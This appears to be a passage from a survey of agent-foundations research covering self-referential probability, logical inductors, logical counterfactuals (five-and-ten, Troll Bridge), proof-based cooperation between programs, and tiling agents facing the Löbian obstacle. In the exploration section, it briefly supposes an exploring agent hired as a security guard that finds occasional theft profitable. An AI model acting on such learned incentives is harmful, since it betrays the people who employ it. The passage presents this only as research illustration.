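Even much weaker self-knowledge can lead to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) assumes only that a reasoner that is certain of something is also certain that it is certain. Let λ be "I am not certain of λ". If the reasoner were certain of λ, it would also be certain that it is certain of λ, and therefore that λ is false. It cannot be certain of both λ and its negation, so it is not certain of λ. But this is what λ states, so a reasoner that follows the argument becomes certain of λ. The contradiction arises when the reasoner accepts the principle as an axiom, and the paper notes that the result does not rule out a reasoner for which the principle happens to be true.

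### The 2013 repair

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way around the problem, found by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They began with Tarski's theorem, which rules out defining truth for a language within that language. One standard response is to define truth in a second, stronger language. Another is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false, but the four researchers objected that this also leaves many useful and harmless properties undefined. They asked instead whether a language could describe the probabilities of its own sentences.

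*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains their condition, called a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

P('φ'), with φ in quotation marks, is the reasoner's own symbol for its probability of φ. In words, whenever this probability lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does.

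Under this principle, P(L) must be exactly 0.5. The reasoner is certain that P(L) is between 0.499 and 0.501, and equally certain for any narrower range around 0.5. But every such range includes numbers on both sides of 0.5, so the reasoner never becomes certain which side P(L) is on. It gives a 50% chance to P(L) being very slightly below 0.5, which matches the probability it gives L. If L had a threshold of 0.3 instead, the reasoner would give a 30% chance to P(L) being very slightly below 0.3.

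The implication in the formula must run in only one direction. If it ran both ways, the sentence G, "my probability for G is below 1", would bring back the contradiction. P(G) would be below 1 if and only if the reasoner were certain that P(G) is below 1. Being certain of that is being certain of G, so P(G) would be below 1 if and only if it were equal to 1.

The proof that suitable probabilities exist uses a rule that turns each coherent assignment into a collection of assignments. For an assignment Q, the collection contains every coherent assignment that is certain of all the range statements true of Q, such as "the probability of φ is between 0.2 and 0.4". Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules of this kind, implies that some assignment belongs to its own collection. That assignment is certain of every range statement that is true of it, as the formula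 requires.

The proof does not show how to find this assignment, and no program could compute it exactly, because it is coherent. The 2013 result therefore handles self-reference only for a logically omniscient reasoner, not for one still partway through a calculation.

The repair also leaves the reasoner unsure of some general claims even when it is certain of every instance. For each whole number n, the reasoner is certain that P(L) is within 1/n of 0.5. If this holds for every n, then P(L) is exactly 0.5 and L is false. The reasoner gives "L is false" a probability of only 50%, so it can give the general claim at most 50%. This violates the Gaifman condition, which requires a reasoner that is certain of every finite batch of instances to be certain of the general claim too.

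The reasoner also cannot be certain of its own reflection principle. If it were certain, and also knew that its probabilities were coherent, it could repeat the argument above, conclude that P(L) is exactly 0.5, and reject L. *Walkthrough* reports that no one yet knew whether a useful weaker principle could be both true of a reasoner and believed by it.

Philosophers have tried other repairs. *How to express self-referential probability* keeps the principle that a reasoner knows its own probabilities but states it with a separate truth predicate. Hartry Field considered a logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, but rejected it because Greg Restall had found a defect much like the one above, in which a theory accepts every instance of a claim but denies the claim itself. *Infinitesimally False* argues that Field gave up on this approach too soon.

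### How a logical inductor predicts its own prices

A logical inductor is computable, and in the long run it gains the same kind of approximate self-knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues call the first of their two main results introspection. Take a series of claims φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and bounds aₙ and bₙ that a fast program can calculate, and any margins δₙ that such a program can calculate and that shrink to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

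- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") is above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") is below εₙ.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within δₙ of either bound. Suppose the price of "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7" is close to 10 cents. The price of "today's price for that claim is between 5 and 15 cents" then approaches $1, because traders' orders can depend on today's prices. If the second claim were cheap, a trader could check the price of the first, buy the second, and collect $1 once the deductive process recalculated that day's prices.

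The second result, paradox resistance, concerns a version of L for each day. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Then

Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.5.

If the price were 49 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying shares in true sentences and gain at least 51 cents on each. If it were 51 cents or more on infinitely many days, the trader could gain just as much by selling shares in false ones. The same argument applies to any distance from 50 cents, however small.

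This result depends on the rule that a small change in price can cause only a small change in a trader's order. Without that rule, a trader could buy a full share at any price below 50 cents and sell a full share at any other price. It would gain at least 50 cents at every price, so no market could avoid losing money to it. A permitted trader must change its order gradually, for example from buying a full share at 49 cents to selling one at 51. At 50 cents it does nothing, and at 49.99 cents it buys a hundredth of a share and gains about half a cent.

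The continuity rule also prevents exact self-knowledge. To force the market to predict correctly which side of 50 cents its price is on, a trader would need an order that jumps at exactly 50 cents, which the rule forbids. The price therefore ends up so close to 50 cents that no permitted strategy can reliably profit from the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. Your confidence should settle so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scan will show.

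The uncertainty lasts only until someone calculates the price for the day in question. Before that day, the inductor's probability for χₙ depends on how precisely the future price is specified. Given that its price for χₙ will be exactly 50 cents, the inductor assigns χₙ a probability near 0, since the sentence is then false. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it assigns a probability of roughly 0.5.

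In the closely related case of the contrary program, program number n outputs 1 exactly if the inductor's price for that output on day n is below 50 cents. The price then approaches 50 cents, and its squared error approaches 0.25, the lowest that any predictor can achieve against such a program.

A logical inductor also gains a limited kind of trust in its axioms. As described earlier, it learns to expect that any particular search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will fail. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for stronger theories, such as the standard axioms of set theory, if those theories are consistent. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would also expect these searches to fail, but it might trust an inconsistent theory for a very long time. If a fast program can list a series of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns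 to distrust the nth theory by day n, even if the shortest contradiction is far longer than anything the inductor has checked.

### Self-knowledge on a particular day

These theorems, like the others about logical inductors, put no limit on how long learning takes, so they do not show how well a reasoner knows itself on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that if a logical inductor is asked only once whether its price for some claim is above 70 cents, its answer depends on whether it has already learned how the question relates to its own prices.

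The weights in their algorithm suggest how slow the correction might be. Suppose the trader that exploits bad prices for χₙ is number 100 on the algorithm's list, and its copy with a $1 budget has a weight of 2^(−101). All the traders together can gain at most $1, and the others can lose at most $2, so this copy's weighted gains cannot exceed $3. Winning 51 cents a bet, it could still win about 10^31 bets before reaching that limit. The market may make fewer mistakes because other traders may correct it sooner, but the argument from this one trader gives no tighter bound.

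We lack an account of how accurately a reasoner with a given amount of computing power should be able to predict itself, and of when it should stop trying. The introspection theorem covers only the inductor's beliefs about its own prices. An agent that has to act also needs beliefs about the outputs it could give, including those its code rules out.

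## How can a reasoner that knows its own code weigh actions it will not take?

To choose between two actions, an agent compares what would happen if it took each one. But a deterministic program gives only one output on a given input, so an agent that knows its own code may be able to prove that it will not take one of the actions. To evaluate that action, it needs a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a computation gave an output that it does not give. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of such claims. Without one, an agent can fail at a task as simple as choosing the more valuable of two banknotes.

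### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two short programs, an agent and a universe, each of which can refer to the other's text. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the universe pays out the amount the agent takes.

```
agent():
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x,
         and if agent() = 10 then universe() = y"
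    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

universe():
    if agent() = 10: return 10
    if agent() = 5: return 5
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it looks as if the search should find no reason to prefer the $5 and the agent should take the $10 by default. Let P be the sentence "if agent() = 5 then universe() = 5, and if agent() = 10 then universe() = 0".

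1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves P. The agent's search then finds a proof with x > y, so the agent returns 5.
2. The universe also returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The second half is true as well. Its premise, "agent() = 10", is false, and in standard logic an "if" sentence with a false premise is true whatever follows the "then".
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument itself, which means it proves □P → P.
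5. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, and it can prove that only because it rejects the $10. P is nevertheless true, so a more reliable proof system would not help. "If agent() = 10 then universe() = 10" is true for the same reason, which is that the agent does not take the $10, and logic gives no grounds for preferring either sentence as a guide to action.

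The agent above slightly favors the $5, since the $10 is only its default. A fairer design would search for proofs of what both actions yield, shortest first, and take the better action according to the first proof it finds. That agent takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But suppose someone rewrites the universe program so that it behaves identically but is much harder to analyze. The genuine proof then gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

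### Why the theory has no answer

AIXI does not have this problem, because it treats its environment as a function that accepts any action. Every program AIXI considers specifies what would happen if AIXI pressed the right button. The five-and-ten agent, however, is part of what it reasons about, and its code determines which action it takes.

Probabilities do not remove the difficulty. The usual way to evaluate an action is to condition on taking it. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, the probability that it gets $10 given that it takes the $10 is

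P(gets 10 and takes 10) / P(takes 10) = 0/0,

which is undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knows its code is always in this position. An agent with limited computing power may escape it for a while, but it too can work out its own action.

People take the $10 without trouble. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows they will take it might believe something absurd about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". That belief is harmless because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option, and because the agent never takes the $10, it never sees evidence that would correct the mistake.

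The right answer also seems obvious to anyone looking at the two programs from outside. We can replace the agent with a program that returns 10 and see that the universe then pays $10. But this requires us to divide the world into an agent and everything else, so that we can swap in another agent. The agent doesn't start with this division, and Demski and Garrabrant think that making it is most of the work.

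### Uncertainty and exploration

A common objection is that no real agent is certain of its own code or hardware. A stray particle might flip a bit, so every action has a probability above zero, and the division by zero never occurs.

Demski and Garrabrant give two replies. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious argument within that 95%. Second, an estimate can be well defined and still be bad. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path, but a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right. The agent reasons that if it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning and many other things will go badly. It concludes that going right is dangerous and keeps going left, even if the right path is better. The agent has estimated how it would fare on the right path if it were broken, but the decision depends on how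 it would fare there if it were working.

This shows that uncertainty is not enough, but it does not show how often real systems make such mistakes. Demski and Garrabrant say they study the problem because the confusion persists in a world where the agent knows everything and only has to pick the larger sum, not because they worry that future machines will have trouble inferring their own actions.

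An agent could instead learn what its actions do through epsilon-exploration, which means taking a random action with some small probability ε. An agent that faced the five-and-ten problem many times would sometimes take the $10 and see that it gets $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat what it learns as applying only to exploratory rounds. One way to ensure this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of its next one.

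An agent that explores learns the effect of taking an action unpredictably, which can differ from the effect of taking it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable in the agent's data. If the agent's policy were to steal, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

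### Acting against the proof

A third repair, called the chicken rule, targets spurious proofs directly. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as diagonalisation against spurious proofs.

The rule works in the five-and-ten problem. The universe program pays $10 to an agent that takes the $10, while P implies that such an agent gets nothing. Together they imply that the agent does not take the $10. A few more lines would therefore turn a proof of P into a proof that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would respond by taking it, which would make P false. So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, and the agent searches far enough for proofs about its own action, it will never find a proof of P, and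 the rule will never be triggered.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes the failure. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or go through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities, is certain of whatever its logic proves, and follows these rules:

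- If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses. If its probability of not crossing is 0, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays off the bridge in a tie.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it had assigned probability 0 to crossing. This can happen only if the agent was certain of something false about itself, so crossing should be safe. But let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10".

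1. Suppose the agent's logic proves B. The agent is then certain of B, so crossing has a lower expected payoff than the stream.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, the only possible reason is that its probability of crossing was 0, and the troll blows up the bridge.
3. So if B has a proof, B is true. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves B.

The agent becomes certain that crossing would be a disaster and takes the stream. If it had instead given its own logic a one-in-a-million chance of being inconsistent, and had expected an explosion only in that case, crossing would have been worth about 9.99998. The argument doesn't depend on how bad the explosion is, so the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001.

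In a simpler version, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Staying off is defensible there, because the agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. One commenter on the essay thought the agent's reasoning was sane as well. The commenter argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge blows up. The essay's author agreed that this was not obviously wrong but compared it to chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to before judging whether it is insane. Otherwise the player might reason in a circle, avoiding a move only because it looks insane when it looks that way only because the player avoids it.

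Exploration does not get the agent safely across, because a random crossing is also a crossing for a dumb reason, and the corresponding troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. If the agent's logic proves B, the agent will cross only when it is exploring or when its probability of crossing is 0. The bridge blows up in either case, and Löb's theorem applies as before. A typical reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards without reasoning about proofs, can do better, because if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses and keeps crossing.

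The essay calls the result a catch-22 because the chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs, but agents that use it fail at Troll Bridge. Spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. The author accepts that Troll Bridge may be too hard and does not rank such cases high among practical concerns. The problem is still useful for testing theories of counterfactuals, and the theories tested so far fail it.

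### Logical inductors at the bridge

An agent can also use a logical inductor's prices to estimate the expected payoff of each action. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the derivation, that if such an agent explores and faces one bridge after another, it might cross safely for a long time and then stop for good once it notices the Löbian proof. The claim came up in an older discussion, and an earlier essay, *passing troll bridge*, examined it and argued that the outcome depends on the details of the market.

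The argument requires that a proof of B make the agent believe B, which apparently happens in the standard algorithm. The algorithm shrinks a trade only if the trader could lose too much in some plausible world. Once B is proved, buying it can't lose money, so a trader can buy an enormous number of shares and outweigh all the other traders.

*passing troll bridge* proposes limiting how many shares a trader can move according to its wealth, and adding a rich trader, the "enforcer", that buys shares in a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. In this version a safe crossing pays 1, an explosion 0 and staying put 0.5, so the enforcer's purchases keep the expected payoff of crossing above that of staying put. Traders who bet against the enforcer have to sell it shares for about 51 cents that nearly always turn out to be worth $1, so they should run out of money before they can outbid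 it. The agent would then keep crossing even if a proof of B appeared, and the Löbian argument would fail.

The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it, although the essay says that every theorem in the original paper still holds for it. The essay does not prove that the opponents go broke, and it assumes that news of safe crossings arrives at least as fast as news of explosions. The designer also already knew the right answer when choosing the enforcer. The author calls the solution "horribly hacky". The author also strongly suspects that, in the five-and-ten problem, a standard inductor could settle on either bill, depending on the order in which proofs arrive.

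### Identical copies

Logical counterfactuals also matter when the world contains another copy of the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), the payoffs are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

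Now suppose the players are identical deterministic programs with identical inputs, and they play once. They must give the same output, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each, and a program that reasons this way cooperates.

The two arguments rest on different counterfactuals. The argument for defecting varies one's own choice while holding the other player's fixed, which here means imagining that a single program gives two different outputs on the same input. The argument for cooperating varies both choices together. It also requires a theory of counterfactuals, because the program has only one output and so one of the two results being compared is logically impossible. The question is harder when the programs are merely similar. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's "logical control" over another program should fall off sharply as the two become less alike,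 and ask how this would work.

### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without settling this question. The simplest design cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This design is fragile because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other if they have unlimited time to search, a result it credits to Vladimir Slepnev. Critch studied FairBotₖ, which considers only proofs of at most k characters so that its search can finish.

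Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other when k is large enough. It may seem that they would defect, since each waits for a proof about the other until its search runs out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Let F be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy". If F has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so F is true. Peano arithmetic can verify this implication. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which then implies that for every large enough k, F has a proof of at most k characters, so both programs find it and cooperate.

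Critch's theorem covers any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will, even if the programs are not copies and use different programming languages. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Soares listed this among the useful results of MIRI's unusual approach.

FairBot and the five-and-ten agent both act on a proof whose conclusion becomes true because they act on it. The five-and-ten agent uses the proof to compare its options and so takes the worse one. FairBot does not calculate what it would get by defecting. Its designers compared whole programs from outside and fixed its rule in advance. FairBot therefore shows that a program can predict another program that is predicting it, but not how an agent should evaluate an action it won't take. The fixed rule also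 makes FairBot cooperate with a program that always cooperates, which gets it 2 when defecting would get it 3. A refinement called PrudentBot defects in that case. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

Programs can also cooperate without proofs. A program can run its opponent's code and respond to the result. With some small probability, it instead acts without running anything, so that two such programs do not simulate each other forever. According to Levine, proponents consider this more robust than the Löbian approach.

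### How long the search must be

In July 2026, while checking open problems for Levine's survey, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since given a computer-checked proof for a specific version of Peano arithmetic. Most of the work went into showing that if a sentence has a proof of length n, arithmetic can prove that this proof exists, in a length bounded by a fixed polynomial in n of degree 16. It follows that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate when k is above some threshold, which the proof does not give.

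Levine's survey, dated September 2026, lists finding such a number as an open problem. It also lists the more general question of how much longer the proof guaranteed by Löb's theorem can be than the proof one starts from, and the question of whether the threshold for cooperation grows only polynomially with the length of the programs. Without answers, nobody can say whether two real programs would have enough computing resources to cooperate this way.

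Duclaux and colleagues also settled a question from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) about what happens when FairBotₖ plays its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. In their formal system, the same swap turns any proof into a valid proof of equal length, so either both programs find the proof they are looking for or neither does, and they make opposite choices. Since FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

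Of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table, 9 remain undecided. In one, FairBotₖ meets a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is the mirror image, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails, so this program cooperates with FairBotₖ. To cooperate in turn, FairBotₖ would have to prove within k characters that another search through proofs of up to k characters fails, and nobody knows whether such a short proof exists.

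## When can a reasoner trust a successor it cannot predict?

An agent that rewrites its own code, or builds another agent to carry on its work, has to decide whether to trust the result. FairBot decides whether to cooperate by trying to prove what its opponent will do. An agent cannot rely on this method with a much more capable successor. Someone who could predict a better chess player's every move could play just as well.

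Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, discuss how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. They named the problem after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what a superhuman mind would do. The online forum LessWrong's entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know which move the extra minute will produce, or the minute would be unnecessary. But the player can trust the extra thinking, and would stop if they expected it to aim at losing, because they know enough about how they think in general to expect it to aim at winning.

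In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) made an early attempt to formalize this kind of trust. They looked for agents that would approve successors very similar to themselves, with the same goals. Such a design is said to "tile" because it repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

The agents in the paper act on proofs. If an agent instead only tested each rewrite, and each rewrite that passed still had an independent 1% chance of ruining the agent, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. Proofs do not add a new risk with each rewrite, because if the axioms are true, so is everything they prove. Yudkowsky thought that this made something like proof suitable for some early rewrites, which would happen in the predictable environment of a computer chip.

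### The Löbian obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. A suggester proposes an action and supplies a proof, in some theory T, that the action is expected to do at least as well as a safe default. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. The suggester can be sophisticated without being trustworthy, because its proposals have no effect without a valid proof.

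Suppose the default is worth 5 points, and the suggester proposes a rewrite that only makes the suggester faster. The new version will keep the same default and still act only on proofs in T. The rewrite is obviously safe, but the agent has to prove that the new version will earn at least 5 points.

1. By reading the new code, the agent can prove that the new version will either take the default or take some action for which T proves "this action is worth at least 5".
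2. The agent doesn't know which action that will be. It therefore needs a general principle: for every action, if T proves that the action is worth at least 5, then it is worth at least 5.
3. Each case of this principle has the form □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ.
4. T would therefore have to prove in advance that every possible action is worth at least 5 points, including the disastrous ones.

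The agent can't do this, so it rejects the rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The agent's designers don't face it when they choose the design, because they believe the theorems of T are true and can argue from that belief. The agent can follow their argument line by line, but it can't prove the belief the argument depends on.

### The button that nobody presses

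Adding the missing principle to T as an axiom about the resulting theory makes that theory inconsistent. The axiom implies that the theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, the theory can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. It then proves every statement, including that harmful rewrites are safe.

Fallenstein and Soares show what this would mean in practice with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. Each day the agent can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice the next day with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons the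 same way every day, so it never presses the button.

An agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory can't complete this argument, because it can't assume that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents the mistake here, and any way around the obstacle must also avoid the mistake. Using probabilities does not automatically help, since a reasoner that satisfies the 2013 reflection principle runs into almost the same paradox.

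### Counting down the generations

An agent can safely trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be standard set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the current version uses T₀ and can't approve another in this way. In general, an agent that starts with Tₙ can be rewritten n times.

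One of the Open Philanthropy reviewers suggested this as an easy solution, since n can be as large as the designers like. An agent that starts with a billion levels could rewrite itself once a second for almost 32 years. Soares replied that MIRI was studying the obstacle as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that the best models of abstract reasoning can't handle a reasoner that reasons about itself. Each successor also has to use a weaker theory than its parent, even though it is supposed to be more capable. The reviewer also suggested that the agent could improve one module at a time while preserving some weak properties. Soares said that MIRI had tried this and quickly found that it didn't help.

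The levels can also go up if the theories trust each other only about certain statements. Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless series of theories that prove only truths, in which each trusts the next about claims such as "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". This lets an agent justify any number of rewrites. A computer must be able to check the claim for each t. "Somebody eventually presses the button" does not have this form, since no check up to a particular time could refute it.

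The method can also handle rewards if later rewards count for less and the total has a limit. The agent can then calculate the most that rewards after time t could add, so it can express a comparison between two totals as a statement about every t.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program, which he called a Gödel machine, works on its task while searching for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, its environment and the reward it should maximize. It makes a rewrite as soon as it proves that rewriting now gives a higher expected reward than continuing to search. This proof must account for any better rewrite the machine might find later, so Schmidhuber argued that each rewrite is optimal, provided that the axioms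 are true.

The agent with a suggester and a verifier is essentially a Gödel machine if its default is to keep using its current design. In the earlier example, the default was a fixed action worth 5 points. A Gödel machine must instead compare a rewrite with everything it would otherwise go on to do, which is much harder to reason about. If the rewritten version will also act on proofs, the machine may need to establish that those proofs lead to good actions, and it then faces the Löbian obstacle.

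Schmidhuber's guarantee applies only to the rewrites a Gödel machine makes, and it doesn't ensure that the machine will ever make one. The machine keeps its old code if it can't prove that an improvement is worthwhile, however good the improvement is.

### Trust with an unspecified number

Benja Fallenstein found a way for a parent and its successor to use the same theory. The idea, parametric polymorphism, takes its name from a programming term for code that works with many types of data. The theory contains a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number, and it includes this principle for every statement φ:

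If κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose an agent approves a successor only if it can prove "everything will stay safe for the next κ steps". The agent checks that the next step is safe, and it knows that its successor will also act only on proofs of this kind. By the principle, the κ − 1 steps after that are safe too, so all κ steps are safe. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor without moving to a weaker theory.

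This avoids the contradiction because each step of trust lowers κ by one. When κ is 0, the principle does not apply, so the theory's theorems are true. This makes the principle true when κ is 1, so the theorems are also true then, and the same reasoning covers every larger number. An outsider can conclude that the agent will be safe forever, but the agent can prove only that it will be safe for κ steps. The solution is only partial because the designers have to state the goal in terms of κ.

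### Reflection in a working theorem prover

In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar applied a related idea in HOL, software that checks proofs in higher-order logic. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of the paper.

Fallenstein and Kumar used HOL to describe a mathematical structure in which all of HOL's axioms hold. Every statement that HOL proves is true in that structure. They then showed how to check that a particular statement means the same thing inside the structure as outside it. When it does, the software can infer φ from "HOL proves φ". This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the construction also assumes the existence of an infinite set larger than any that the usual axioms can prove to exist. The software with this assumption trusts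 the software without it, much as T₁ trusts T₀.

Fallenstein and Kumar could also leave the level of trust unspecified, as κ does, by using an infinite series of such assumptions, each stronger than the last. They called this "model polymorphism" and intended it for verifying programs that replace their own code.

The external reviewer pointed out that they had not tested the approach on any such program and warned that it might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. HOL also seemed to lack a program, written within its own logic, that could run and check proofs, and a self-updating system would need one. Soares agreed. Kumar was leading a follow-up project, but unpolished parts of HOL had slowed it. Soares added that MIRI hoped to encourage specialists in software verification to develop tools for systems that change themselves, not to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

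### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) avoids the obstacle in a simple case by changing what the agent has to prove. Someone asks a program either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. We want every program in the line of succession to take the chocolate.

A natural definition calls a program good if every program in every chain of successors that starts with it takes the chocolate. Let B be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is good. To accept a copy of itself, B has to prove that every program it can prove good really is good. This includes programs that refuse the chocolate. Those programs are not good, so B would have to prove that its own theory never proves they are good, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

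Payor's alternative definition calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in this same sense. If B uses this definition instead, B is good as long as the following holds for every program Y:

If there is a proof that Y is good, then there is a proof that Y is good.

This is trivially true, so B accepts its copy. The definition refers to itself only inside a claim about proofs, which is legitimate for the same reason a quine is. One commenter worried that several definitions might fit the description and that programs using different ones would not trust each other, but later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all such definitions are provably equivalent.

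B has still proved only that each of its distant successors will come with a proof, not that the successor will take the chocolate. An outside observer who trusts the theory can accept each proof in turn and conclude that every program takes the chocolate.

Payor says the idea is at least 13 years old and calls the method brittle. For example, B rejects a program that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof of the successor's goodness exists. Such a program is equally safe, but B would have to trust its own theory to accept it.

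The method also fails for goals that an agent must eventually achieve. In the button example, suppose a program counts as good if it presses the button or hands over to a provably good successor. A program could then hand over to a copy of itself if it can prove the copy good, and press the button otherwise. This program is good in either case. It can prove this, so it always hands over, and no copy ever presses the button.

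Another commenter proposed accepting a small risk in each generation, as long as the risks shrink fast enough. If the chance of failure is 1% in the first generation and halves with each one after that, the total risk never reaches 2%. Payor replied that we would then need a reason to trust the probabilities. The best approach Payor knew of was logical induction, which includes a theorem about a reasoner's trust in its own later probabilities.

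### Trusting one's later beliefs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left the problem open for agents that use probabilities. One difficulty is that a high probability can fall when new evidence arrives, so an untrusted suggester could mislead an agent by presenting only the evidence on one side. An agent can accept a valid proof from any source because the proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns.

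But probabilities also allow a kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem does not rule out. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors acquire it. Take a series of claims φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and thresholds p₁, p₂, p₃, … that a fast program can calculate, and let f(n) be some day after day n. Their self-trust theorem states that

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)].

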